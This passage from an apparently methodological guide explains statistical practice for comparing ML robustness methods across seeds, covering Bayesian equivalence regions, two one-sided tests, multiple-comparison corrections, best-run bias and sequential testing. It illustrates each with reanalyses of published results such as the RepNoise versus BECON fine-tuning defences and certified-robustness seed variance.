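Critics of Bayesian methods object that researchers can reach different conclusions from the same runs by choosing different priors. Benavoli and colleagues reply that researchers can check the effect of this choice. In a rank-based Bayesian test on the 54 datasets, they moved the prior from one extreme to the other, and the reported probabilities changed by at most about six percentage points. This is reassuring for 54 datasets, but for six runs the range in the table above is 20 points.

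The choice of model can affect the result more than the choice of prior. Their rank-based test gave a probability of 0.91 that AODE is practically better than a decision tree. Their hierarchical model gave a probability of 0.46 that AODE is practically better and 0.51 that the two are practically equivalent. They prefer the hierarchical model because it accounts for how uncertain the result is on each dataset.

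The other main objection is that a posterior probability of 0.95, unlike a significance level of 0.05, doesn't guarantee an error rate. Benavoli and colleagues respond that error rates are the wrong concern because no two methods are exactly equal, and that the region of practical equivalence reduces false alarms anyway. If the true gap is well inside the region, the posterior probability of a practical difference shrinks towards zero as more runs are added.

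When two methods have equal spread across seeds, a vague prior gives a probability above 0.95 that one is better exactly when the one-sided p-value is below 0.05. A researcher who ignores the region of practical equivalence and announces whichever method passes 0.95 will therefore announce a false winner 10% of the time when the methods are identical. The rate is higher if they add runs until one method passes, because the stopping rule affects how often they make mistakes even though it doesn't affect the posterior. Researchers who want a Bayesian analysis with a known error rate can simulate the whole procedure in advance, including the stopping rule.

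### A nonsignificant difference does not show equal robustness

Researchers often describe a new method as "on par" with an older one because the difference is not significant, but with few runs almost any difference is nonsignificant. Comparing RepNoise and BECON at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ gave a p-value of 0.95, yet with the vague prior, the probability that the true gap is within 5 points is only 0.29.

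Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, avoid this mistake. They developed an image classifier that looks at several parts of a picture in turn, and tested versions of it on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons. They trained each version with three seeds. One version included a component that blurs the edges of each view, and it averaged 85.27% accuracy, compared with 85.17% for the version without it. The gap was 0.10 points, and the 95% interval, paired by seed, ran from −0.62 to 0.82. They write that the study characterises seed variation "without establishing equivalent performance". (They fine-tuned the classifiers on other images from ImageNet-R, so the score says less about robustness to unfamiliar images than the collection's usual use would.)

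In a second comparison from the same study, a version that can also stop looking early differed from the version without blurring by only 0.03 points. The interval for this gap ran from −1.79 to 1.72, more than twice as wide as the interval in the first comparison, so the evidence that the two versions perform alike is weaker even though the gap is smaller.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. Instead of assuming that the methods are equal, it assumes that they differ by at least the margin δ, and the researcher needs evidence to reject that. Regulators needed such a test for generic drugs, which must act like the original, and Schuirmann described the standard version in 1987. It consists of two one-sided tests:

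1. The lower test asks whether the true gap could be −δ or less. Its statistic is t = (observed gap + δ) / standard error.
2. The upper test asks whether the true gap could be δ or more. Its statistic is t = (δ − observed gap) / standard error.

The researcher declares the methods equivalent only if both tests reject at the 0.05 level, so the p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two. Running two tests requires no correction. If the true gap equals δ, the procedure can wrongly declare equivalence only if the upper test rejects, which happens 5% of the time.

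The same decision can be read from a confidence interval. The lower test rejects when the observed gap minus t* standard errors is above −δ, and the upper test rejects when the observed gap plus t* standard errors is below δ. Here t* cuts off 5% on one side of the t-distribution. Both tests therefore reject exactly when the interval

observed gap ± t* × standard error

lies entirely between −δ and δ. This is a 90% interval, because it leaves out 5% at each end. Knopov and Shvai recommend publishing it alongside the margin, so that readers who prefer a different margin can reach their own verdict.

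For the first ImageNet-R comparison, the 90% interval runs from −0.39 to 0.59. The two versions would count as equivalent with a margin of one point (p = 0.017) but not with a margin of half a point (p = 0.07). For the second comparison, the interval runs from about −1.2 to 1.2, so that pair would not count as equivalent even with a one-point margin, although its observed gap is smaller. Li and colleagues set no margin before the runs, and a margin chosen after seeing the interval could give either result.

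A difference can also be both significant and negligible. When Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates for fine-tuning BERT on MNLI, the gap was 0.40 points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is significant, but it lies entirely within one point of zero, so the difference is negligible with a one-point margin. On SST-2, the interval ran from 0.67 to 1.01, so the learning rates are equivalent with a two-point margin but narrowly miss equivalence with a one-point margin.

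### How many runs equivalence takes

Knopov and Shvai derive a formula for the number of runs. Suppose that the true gap is zero. The methods pass if the observed gap is no further from zero than δ − 1.645 standard errors. For a power of 80%, the observed gap has to fall in that range 80% of the time, which leaves 10% beyond each end. In a bell curve, 10% lies more than 1.282 standard errors above the centre, so δ must equal 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors. Solving for the number of runs of each method gives

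n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (s_A² + s_B²) / δ².

The equivalence test needs about 9% more runs than a test to detect a difference of the same size, because its sample-size factor is 8.56 rather than 7.85.

In the case study, the comparison of joint energy-based models, each method had two runs. The observed gap was 0.56 points, and an equivalence test with a margin of one point gave p = 0.33, so it did not establish equivalence. With a pooled standard deviation of 0.80 points, the 90% interval typically extends about 2.3 points either side of the gap, so it can't fit inside the margin unless the two runs of each method are unusually close together. In a simulation with that much noise, two runs of each method established equivalence only about 3% of the time, even when the true gap was zero.

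The formula gives 11 runs of each method, and allowing for the uncertainty in the standard deviations raises this to 12. The number depends strongly on the margin.

| Margin (points) | Runs of each method, if the true gap is zero |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 21 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 |

They advise using at least five runs even when the formula gives fewer, because it is unreliable below that. The formula's run counts are minimums, since they are calculated for methods that are exactly equal. If the true gap were the observed 0.56 points, 12 runs of each method would establish equivalence with a one-point margin only 36% of the time, and 80% power would take about 42 runs of each. All of these figures rely on a standard deviation estimated from four runs. Even if both methods vary equally, the 95% interval for that standard deviation means the required number of runs could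 be anywhere from 4 to about 430, rather than 12.

Real runs show the same problem. Using ten pairs of small image classifiers, Knopov and Shvai established that two optimisers are equivalent within a one-point margin, and that two activation functions are too. When they used only two of the ten pairs, 2% to 4% of the possible selections gave the same result, compared with 7% to 9% when they used five.

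If RepNoise and BECON had equal true means after 20 epochs, it would take about 77 runs of each to show that they are equivalent within a 5-point margin. If the true gap were 2 points, it would take about 154 runs of each. With this much variation between runs, a paper with three seeds has no realistic chance of showing that the two defences are equally robust.

### Equivalence tests and the Bayesian region

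The two approaches are closer than they look. With a vague prior, the posterior probability that the gap lies beyond either end of the region equals the p-value of the corresponding one-sided test, exactly for paired runs and nearly so for Welch's test. Therefore

probability inside the region = 1 − p_lower − p_upper.

An equivalence test requires each p-value to be below 0.05, while the Bayesian rule is slightly stricter and requires their sum to be below 0.05. The p-value of 0.024 for the two optimisers corresponds to a probability of about 0.96 that the gap is within one point, and the p-value of 0.021 for the activation functions corresponds to about 0.97, so both pairs pass under either rule.

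Knopov and Shvai object that the Bayesian region has neither a controlled error rate nor a formula for the number of runs. Both objections are much weaker when the prior is vague. Any pair of methods that passes the Bayesian rule then also passes the equivalence test, so the rule's error rate can't be higher than the test's. The test's formula for the number of runs also works for the Bayesian rule, because in a study with 80% power, one of the test's two p-values is almost always negligible when the other is near 0.05.

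An informative prior can satisfy the equivalence rule without any data. Suppose a researcher believes that the gap between any two defences is usually small, and expresses this as a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The probability that the gap is within 5 points is then 0.988 before anyone trains a model, so RepNoise and BECON would count as equivalent under the rule with no runs. A paper that claims equivalence from an informative prior should therefore also report the probability before the runs and the result under a vague prior.

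Neither approach protects against rare failures. Suppose a new defence matches the old one except that one run in ten collapses and scores 60 points worse. Its mean is then 6 points worse, outside the 5-point margin. But five runs include no collapse 59% of the time, and if the scores otherwise vary little, the researcher will then declare the two defences equivalent. Knopov and Shvai recommend inspecting the individual runs for such failures and separately estimating how often they happen. Even if no run collapses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collapse rate is 45% after five runs and about 10% after 30.

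## Several shifts, several methods and tuned settings

The tests described so far compare two methods under one attack, but a robustness paper usually reports several attacks or shifts, often for several methods. Nguyen and colleagues tested RepNoise, BECON and a third defence, TAR, under twelve attacks, six that varied the number of epochs and six that varied the learning rate. The scores for 5 epochs and for a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ are identical, so these are probably the same attack, which leaves eleven. With one seed each, BECON has a lower harmful score than RepNoise under seven attacks and a higher one under four. A researcher could test each attack separately or test the average score across attacks, and should decide which before seeing the scores.

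### Separate tests or one average

Suppose two methods are equally robust to ten shifts, and a researcher tests each shift at the 0.05 level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real rate is usually lower because the researcher tests the same trained models on every shift, and a run that does well on one shift often does well on others.

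The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 for ten tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the tests are related. Holm's procedure, published in 1979, gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. With four shifts and p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.300, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125, so only the first difference is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three are significant.

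A researcher can also decide in advance that a method wins if it is significantly better on at least half the shifts. Colas and colleagues derive the significance threshold, α, for a similar rule that compares two learning curves at 100 points and requires 50 significant differences. If the methods are identical, the expected number of false positives is 100α, so the chance of reaching 50 is at most 100α/50. Setting α to 0.025 keeps that chance to at most 5%, and the same α works for five shifts out of ten.

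The other approach is to average each run's scores over all ten shifts and test the averages once, at the 0.05 level. The researcher must fix the list of shifts and their weights before training, or they can drop the shifts where the new method did badly.

### What ten shifts cost in runs

Testing ten shifts takes more training runs than testing one, because the threshold is stricter. It doesn't take ten times as many, because each trained model can be tested on all ten. When the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.005, the bell-curve value rises from 1.96 to 2.81, so the factor in the run-count formula rises from 7.85 to 13.3. For a gain of one standard deviation, each method then needs 27 runs instead of 16. With 20 runs of each, power falls from 86% to about 57%. With three runs of each and equal spreads, the observed gap has to reach 4.6 pooled standard deviations instead of 2.3 to pass the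 threshold.

The table compares this with a test of the average, assuming that every shift has the same standard deviation across runs and that a run's scores on any two shifts correlate at 0.5.

| True gain of the new method | Runs of each method to detect the gain on a given shift, with Bonferroni | Runs of each method to detect the average gain |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation on all ten shifts | 27 | 9 |
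| One standard deviation on five shifts, none on the rest | 27 | 35 |
| One standard deviation on one shift, none on the rest | 27 | About 860 |

The average is much cheaper when the method helps everywhere, and useless when it helps on a single shift.

To claim that a method is better on every shift, a researcher can test each shift at the 0.05 level without correction. If the claim is false, the method fails to help on at least one shift, and that shift would pass its test at most 5% of the time. However, if the tests were independent and the method gained one standard deviation on each shift, the researcher would need 32 runs of each method for an 80% chance of passing all ten tests.

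Bouthillier and colleagues discuss two older proposals for comparing methods on several datasets. In 2006, Janez Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treats each dataset as one observation. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine learning papers typically use only three to five datasets, which gives this test very little power. With five datasets, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so it can never reach 0.05. In 2017, Rotem Dror and colleagues proposed accepting a method only if it improves on all the datasets. This works better with few datasets but becomes very strict with many.

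### How much averaging reduces the noise

If k shifts have the same standard deviation σ and any two of them correlate at ρ, the average has

variance = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a seed's luck had low correlation across datasets. The paper tests probes, small networks that read a language model's internal activations and estimate how reliable its answer is. A probe scores 1 if it ranks answers by reliability perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance. Across five seeds of one kind of probe, trained on a different task from the test, the standard deviation of the score was 0.10 on one set of science questions and 0.05 for the average over three datasets. Three independent and equally noisy datasets would give 0.10/√3, or 0.058, so a seed that was lucky on one dataset was apparently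 not much luckier on the others. The estimate is rough, since a standard deviation from five runs could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

By contrast, RepNoise's scores at the two rerun attack settings rise and fall together, so averaging them removes almost none of the seed noise.

Averaging over datasets doesn't replace repeated runs either. Stacey and colleagues cite the lower variance of the average in support of their single-seed main tables. Yet that seed scored 0.30 on the three-dataset average, 1.6 standard deviations above the five-seed mean of 0.22. For a last-layer probe tested only on the science questions, the single seed scored −0.33 and the five-seed mean was −0.02.

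### What an average hides

Over the eleven attacks, the average harmful score is 34.59 for RepNoise, 34.35 for BECON and 51.18 for TAR. RepNoise and BECON have similar averages but differ widely on individual attacks. BECON is 12.9 points better after 10 epochs, while RepNoise is 24.7 points better at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Overall, BECON does much better against weak attacks and worse against several intermediate ones. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the intermediate results but conclude that BECON has "the most robust overall defense profile", which the average barely supports.

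The average also depends on which attacks the researcher includes. Adding more attacks with few epochs would put BECON ahead, and adding more at intermediate settings would put RepNoise ahead. Neither average describes an attacker who tries every setting and keeps the most harmful model. Against that attacker, RepNoise scores 56.1, BECON 54.8 and TAR 56.1, so none of the defences helps much. Researchers who test an average should therefore also report the gap and its confidence interval for each shift, and state whether the average or the worst case matters for the intended use.

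### Why rankings change between benchmarks

The ranking of methods can change from one shift to another, as some gain and others lose. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published scores for 22 methods that try to stop models from relying on misleading patterns. In the Waterbirds benchmark, for example, most water birds appear in front of water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The score is the model's accuracy on the group of images it handles worst, such as water birds on land.

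The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and scores on the two were negatively correlated. Scores varied across methods on both benchmarks, with a mean of 78.4 and a standard deviation of 6.2 points on Waterbirds, and a mean of 37.8 and a standard deviation of 5.8 points on NICO++. It is therefore unlikely that all the methods had reached the ceiling on one benchmark, leaving only noise to separate them.

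Bell and colleagues argue that the benchmarks measure different things. For each one, they trained a model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on the rare groups, which discourages it from using the misleading pattern. They then calculated

K = log(likelihood of the worst group's labels under the reweighted model / likelihood under the ordinary model).

A high K means that the misleading pattern is a large part of what makes the task hard. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made predictions for the worst group less accurate by this measure. Methods tended to rank more similarly on benchmarks with similar values of K, although this didn't hold for three of the benchmarks examined.

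More seeds can't fix this disagreement. Suppose the true gap between two methods varies across benchmarks with standard deviation τ. With n runs of each method on each of B benchmarks, trained separately, the average gap has

variance = τ²/B + (s_A² + s_B²)/(nB).

Adding runs shrinks only the second term. If τ is 5 points and each method's standard deviation across runs is 2 points, four benchmarks with three runs each give a standard error of 2.6 points. Using 100 runs each lowers it only to 2.5, while doubling the number of benchmarks lowers it to 1.9. (A hierarchical model can estimate τ from the data.)

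Extra seeds also reuse the same test images. Bell and colleagues list NICO++ scores of 33.33, 35.56 and 37.78, which match 15, 16 and 17 out of 45. This suggests that the worst group probably contains a few dozen images or fewer, so the ranking may depend partly on which images are in it.

For a new dataset, they recommend choosing the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest K. On five of eight datasets, this worked better than choosing the method with the best average over valid benchmarks. Some of the gains were tiny, such as 59.25 against 58.81 on a collection of household photographs, and the table gives no standard deviations.

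The same problem appears in the probe study by Stacey and colleagues. Among the probing methods they tested on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, HUQ-SATMD was the best (0.59) when the training data came from a mixture of other datasets, but the second worst (−0.14) when the data came from a single dataset for the same task. That difference is far larger than the seed noise they measured.

### Reporting the best run

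Reporting only the best of several training runs makes a method look better than it is. For normally distributed scores, the expected best of three runs is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard deviations above the mean. The last column of the table shows the probability that the best of n runs beats a single run of an identical method, which is n/(n + 1) because each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to be the best.

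| Runs to choose from | Expected advantage, in standard deviations | Chance of beating one run of an identical method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95% |

Comparing the best of the same number of runs from each method is fair only if the methods vary equally, because it favors the more erratic one. RepNoise's best run after 20 epochs scored 15.74 and BECON's scored 24.57, so RepNoise is 8.8 points better on best runs but 6.8 points worse on means.

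The same bias affects the best score in a table of many methods. If ten methods are equally good and each has three runs, the highest of the ten means will be about 0.9 standard deviations too high on average. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend highlighting every method that is statistically indistinguishable from the best one. They add that with hundreds of competitors, any choice of winner is partly arbitrary.

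Even a small replication can show how uncertain a lead is. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compares a weight-editing method with several baselines on how often the model answers honestly. The paper repeats the comparison with two more sampling seeds, which change the words the model generates but not its weights. On three of the models, the lead over the best baseline ranged from 0.8 to 11.1 points across seeds, and three of the six new confidence intervals included zero. The original seed gave the largest lead on one model and tied for the largest on another. By chance, a seed would lead or tie on at least two of three models about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the original seed was selected for its results.

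### Tuning and the randomness of hyperparameter search

Choosing hyperparameters by their score on the shifted test set is another way of reporting the best run. If twenty settings are equally good, the highest score among them will be about 1.9 standard deviations too high on average. If the settings differ, some of the gain is real, but the older method might have gained as much from the same search. Bell and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which ordinary training was surprisingly robust after enough tuning.

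To compare the methods fairly, a researcher gives both the same search budget and chooses settings on validation data that don't come from the test shifts. The researcher then trains models with those settings on new seeds and discards the scores from the search. Stacey and colleagues partly followed this approach when they used the science questions to choose between two versions of their own method, then reported results with and without that dataset.

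The hyperparameter search also adds variance. Bouthillier and colleagues compared sources of variance on five tasks by changing one source of randomness at a time and training 200 models for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. They then ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches of up to 200 trials with each of three search methods. On average, these searches caused about as much variance as the initial weights. None of the tasks measured robustness to an attack or a shifted test set, so the proportions may differ for robustness.

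Most researchers search once, then train the winning settings with several seeds. These runs are correlated because they share any luck in the search. The formula for an average over k shifts also gives the variance of the mean of k such runs, if ρ is the correlation between runs. This variance approaches ρσ² as k grows, so extra runs eventually stop helping. In the most favourable of the five tasks, a mean of many runs that differed only in their initial weights was about as precise as a mean of two runs with separate searches. Randomising everything except the search, including the data split, made the mean as precise as that of 2 to 100 runs with separate searches, depending on the task. For 100 runs, this took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for repeating the search each time. A researcher who can run only one search should therefore vary as much of the rest as possible,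 unless the claim is about one fixed dataset.

### Adding runs after seeing the result

If a researcher gets a p-value of 0.08 with five runs, then trains five more models and tests again, the second test adds another chance of a false positive. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that, for normally distributed data with a known standard deviation, testing at the 0.05 level after each of two equal batches gives a false positive rate of 8%, and testing after each of five gives 14%. Five independent tests would give 23%, but here the rate is lower because each test reuses the earlier data. The rate keeps growing with more tests, so a researcher with unlimited compute would eventually find a significant difference between identical methods.

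The simplest solution is to fix the number of runs in advance and test once. A sequential plan allows early stopping but uses stricter thresholds. With five equally spaced looks at the data, Pocock's plan requires a p-value below 0.016 at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming plan starts with a threshold that is almost impossible to meet and relaxes it to 0.041 at the last look. To keep 80% power, the maximum number of runs must be higher than in a fixed study, by about 23% for Pocock's plan and about 3% for O'Brien–Fleming. Both plans can save many runs if the true gap is large. The thresholds assume a known standard deviation, so they are unreliable if the first look comes after only two or three runs.

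Rerunning only the settings where the new method is losing, as Nguyen and colleagues did for BECON, can also produce a sizeable bias. Suppose two methods are identical, and a researcher trains one run of each for every attack setting, then adds two more of each wherever the new method is behind. On average, the reported gap will favour the new method by 0.38 standard deviations, and the new method will appear ahead in about 65% of settings. Using three-seed gaps instead of first-seed gaps at the two rerun settings raises BECON's average lead across the eleven attacks from 0.2 points to 4.1. Some of the increase may reflect BECON's true performance, but finding out would require extra seeds at the other nine settings too.

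### Gains that come from ordinary accuracy

A new method may do better on a shifted test set only because it produces better models overall. This is still useful, but it doesn't show that the method makes models more robust to the shift.

Comparing how much accuracy each method loses under the shift can mislead. Suppose the old method scores 92% on ordinary data and 70% on shifted data, and the new one scores 94% and 73%. The new method loses 21 points instead of 22, so it looks slightly more robust. But if, among models trained in the usual way, each extra point of ordinary accuracy comes with 1.5 extra points of shifted accuracy, a model with 94% ordinary accuracy should score 73% on the shifted data. The new method then adds no robustness beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

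A better test has four steps:

1. Train a range of ordinary models that differ in size, training time or amount of data.
2. Fit a line that predicts their shifted accuracy from their ordinary accuracy. It often helps to replace each accuracy p with log(p/(1 − p)) first, because gains near 100% are harder to achieve.
3. For each run of the two methods, calculate how far its shifted accuracy lies above or below the line. Researchers often call this distance effective robustness.
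4. Compare the two methods' distances with Welch's t-test, counting each run once.

The line is uncertain, so the researcher should also resample the ordinary models and check whether the conclusion changes. Seeds of a single method are a poor substitute for these models because their ordinary accuracies differ little, and much of the difference is measurement noise, which flattens the line. If noise halved the slope in the example from 1.5 to 0.75, the prediction for the new method would be 71.5%, and the method would seem to gain 1.5 points in robustness.

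Robustness is easier to compare when two methods have almost the same ordinary performance. Stacey and colleagues compared a probe that averages the activations over all the words of an answer with one that uses only the last word. The probes scored 0.58 and 0.57 on familiar data, but 0.25 and 0.09 when the training data came from a different task. Higher ordinary performance can't explain the second difference, but the comparison used only one seed of each probe.

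A defence against harmful fine-tuning can lower the harmful score by making the model worse at everything or harder to fine-tune for any purpose. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compared BECON with an undefended model. BECON scored 4.6 points lower on one set of science questions and 3.7 lower on a test of everyday reasoning, but 3.6 higher on a test of truthfulness. After fine-tuning on harmless tasks, it did as well as the undefended model at judging film reviews, better at sorting news articles and 2.2 points worse at school mathematics. So BECON doesn't seem to block fine-tuning in general, but the table of these results doesn't include RepNoise. A new comparison of the two defences would need to measure performance after harmless fine-tuning for every run of both.

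## How often published robustness gains lie within seed noise

Papers on robust training usually report a table of scores and leave readers to judge whether the differences are real. If the table gives means, standard deviations and the number of runs, readers can test for significance themselves. Otherwise they have to use an estimate of seed noise from another study, and the result depends on how well that estimate applies.

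### Rebuilding a test from a printed table

In adversarial training, a model learns from images that an attack program has altered. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) introduces ADR, a method that changes the labels for those images. ADR mixes the correct label with predictions made using a running average of the model's earlier weights, so the label no longer says that an image is certainly a cat. It relies more on those predictions as training goes on.

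They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 five times with ADR and five times without. They then attacked each model with a program that takes 100 small steps, each towards a larger error. Average robust accuracy was 54.91% with ADR and 52.60% without, and the printed standard deviations were 0.128 and 0.182. Putting these into Welch's formula gives

standard error = √(0.128²/5 + 0.182²/5) = 0.0995

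t = (54.91 − 52.60) / 0.0995 = 23.2.

The t of 23 is slightly too high, but the difference is not in doubt. Wu and colleagues also report the individual runs, so readers can check the standard deviations.

| Run | Without ADR | With ADR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.80 | 55.13 |
| 2 | 52.28 | 54.88 |
| 3 | 52.74 | 54.92 |
| 4 | 52.55 | 54.91 |
| 5 | 52.63 | 54.73 |

The printed standard deviations divide by n, which some software does by default. The usual formula divides by n − 1 and gives 0.143 and 0.203. With these larger values, t is 20.8 on 7.2 degrees of freedom, the p-value is below one in a million, and the 95% interval for the gain is 2.05 to 2.58 points. Readers who suspect this problem can multiply the printed deviations by √(n/(n − 1)), which is 1.12 for five runs, 1.22 for three and 1.41 for two. The correction doesn't change the conclusion here because the gap is 13 pooled standard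 deviations, but it could change a borderline result with three runs.

Means and standard deviations are not enough to rebuild a test paired by seed, because they don't show how the partners' scores correlate.

The ten runs also show that the paper's main results came from run 1 of each method, because the ordinary accuracies in the main table, 82.52% without ADR and 82.41% with it, match that run exactly. Run 1 has the highest robust accuracy of the five for both methods, so the main table probably overstates the typical robust accuracy of both. The gap between the methods is almost the same in run 1 (2.33 points) as on average (2.31).

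### Spreads that don't measure seed noise

The number after a ± sign can be a standard deviation or a standard error. Suppose two methods with three runs each differ by 0.4 points, and the table lists ±0.2 for both. If 0.2 is the standard deviation, t is 2.45 and the p-value is 0.07. If it is the standard error, t is 1.41 and the p-value is 0.23. When this information is missing from the caption, it is safer to assume the standard error, since that gives the larger p-value.

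Some papers report the spread from evaluating one trained model repeatedly, rather than from training several models. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (Patil, Tuttle and colleagues, 2021) proposes SNAP, which adds random noise to each image before the model classifies it and averages the predictions over several noisy copies. Because of the noise, the same model gets a slightly different score each time. With eight noisy copies, the paper reports an ordinary accuracy of 80.9 ± 0.10, with the deviation taken over ten test runs, according to the caption. The deviation falls from 0.22 with one copy to 0.08 with sixteen, as expected when averaging over more copies reduces the noise. The model without SNAP scores 81.7%. If a reader treated that figure as exact and mistook the ten test runs for ten training runs, they would find a t of about 25 for the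 difference, but this t applies only to the one trained model and doesn't account for variation between training runs.

Repeating the evaluation is reasonable when a defence involves no training. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) tests a method that nudges each image just before an existing model classifies it. The paper evaluates each model three times and averages the scores. The models are the useful observations for a significance test, since different research groups trained them. On the eight adversarially trained models in the main CIFAR-10 table, the method raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, by 4.5 to 9.2 points. The average gain is 7.0 points with a standard deviation of 1.4, so a paired test gives a t of about 14. But the attacks appear to target the models without the nudge. An attacker who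 anticipated the nudge might do better, and a p-value doesn't account for that.

Another common problem is that papers report the spread across seeds for only one of the two methods. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, propose a method for making models resist attacks even on classes with few training images. They tested it on a version of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, in which the largest class has ten times as many training images as the smallest. Over five runs, its accuracy under a 20-step attack averaged 22.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.16. They take this small spread as a sign that their improvements are not due to random fluctuations. But they report only a single score, 21.85%, for the strongest rival, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the model's weights during training.

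A reader can still test whether AWP's single score could be another run of the new method. If AWP's scores vary across seeds as much as the new method's, the standard error of the gap is 0.16 × √(1 + 1/5), or 0.17 points. The gap of 0.46 points then gives a t of 2.7 on 4 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.056. The paper's comparison table shows a slightly larger lead, 0.57 points, because it uses the new method's first run instead of the mean of all five.

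Published tables can also contain copying errors, which are worth checking for before testing anything. In a test on CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, Cho and colleagues list five scores for AWP with a ResNet-18 and the same five, to the last digit, for AWP with a much larger network. Networks of such different sizes would not plausibly match this closely, so one row is probably a copy of the other.

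### When a table has no spread at all

Many tables give one score per method and no measure of spread. The reader can then work out how small the seed noise would have to be for the gain to count as significant. For one run of each method with equal standard deviations s, the gap has a standard error of s√2. The gap is significant at the 0.05 level if it is more than 1.96 times that, so

largest acceptable s = gap / 2.77.

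A gain of 1 point between single runs is distinguishable from seed noise only if the standard deviation across seeds is below 0.36 points. If a table gives only means, the limit is the gain divided by about 2.3 for three runs of each method, or by about 1.5 for five. A reader can compare this limit with the spread across seeds for similar models, attacks and datasets. The comparison is too generous if the researchers published the best of several runs.

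### Certified robustness

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, make the strongest claim that published gains are smaller than seed noise. They trained ten small networks on MNIST handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, varying only the training seed within each group. They then used a verification program, α,β-CROWN, to try to certify 100 test images per network against changes of up to ε to every pixel.

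At ε = 0.007, the MNIST networks averaged 54.3% certified accuracy, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of about 83 points between the best and worst seeds. For the Mars networks, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare these figures with the largest gain reported in each of eleven papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026. The gains range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, with a median of 5, and none of the papers gives a confidence interval. Because every gain is smaller than the 11.8-point standard deviation, they conclude that published results in the field are "likely unconvincing".

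Their measurements show that ordinary networks can differ enormously in certified accuracy. The conclusion about the eleven papers is much weaker, for several reasons.

Comparing a gain with the standard deviation s of single runs can mislead, because the uncertainty in the gain also depends on n, the number of runs of each method. The standard error of the gap is s√(2/n), which equals s only when n = 2. With 30 runs of each method, a t-test detects a gain of one standard deviation 97% of the time, so a gain smaller than s can be well established. With one run each, the comparison is too lenient, since a gain of exactly s would have a p-value of about 0.48 even if s were known. Le and Cao do not report how many runs each of the eleven papers used, though that number matters as much as the spread.

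They also used a chi-square test to check whether the true standard deviation exceeds the published gains. The Mars networks' standard deviation was significantly larger than 8.5 points, the second-largest gain (p = 0.046). But they ran this test only on the largest of six standard deviations, measured at ε = 0.0009. At the other five values of ε, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and five of the eleven gains are larger than 6.3 points.

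The bigger problem is that the spread may not apply to the methods in the eleven papers. Le and Cao trained their networks with cross-entropy loss, the usual objective for classifiers, which trains for correct answers on unaltered images and does nothing to make those answers provable. Certified-robustness researchers train networks so that proofs succeed, for example by penalising the worst error that a proof can't rule out. They usually certify MNIST models at limits of 0.1 or more, over ten times the limits in this experiment. One of the eleven papers, by Cullen and colleagues, appears to improve the proof and not the training, so both scores can come from the same trained network and most of the seed noise cancels.

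The limits that Le and Cao chose also make the spread look dramatic, because average certified accuracy falls from high to low over that range. On MNIST it falls from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. At that slope, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the limit a network can withstand, which is 14% of 0.007. That much variation between seeds in the size of attack a network can provably resist is still a concern, but a less alarming one.

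Le and Cao emphasise that the spread in certified accuracy is up to 500 times the spread in ordinary accuracy. But they stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached a set threshold (99.4% for MNIST), which made the ordinary accuracies almost equal. The ratio would probably be smaller if every network had trained for the same number of steps.

### Lucky seeds and lucky images

With only 100 test images per network, part of the spread could come from the images and not from the seeds. To check this, Le and Cao split the images into two halves and correlated the networks' scores on them. If the correlation is r, about 2r/(1 + r) of the variance in the full score would carry over to new images. This is the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing.

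| Dataset and limit ε | Mean certified accuracy | Standard deviation | Correlation between halves | Share of variance that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.989 | 99% |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.986 | 99% |
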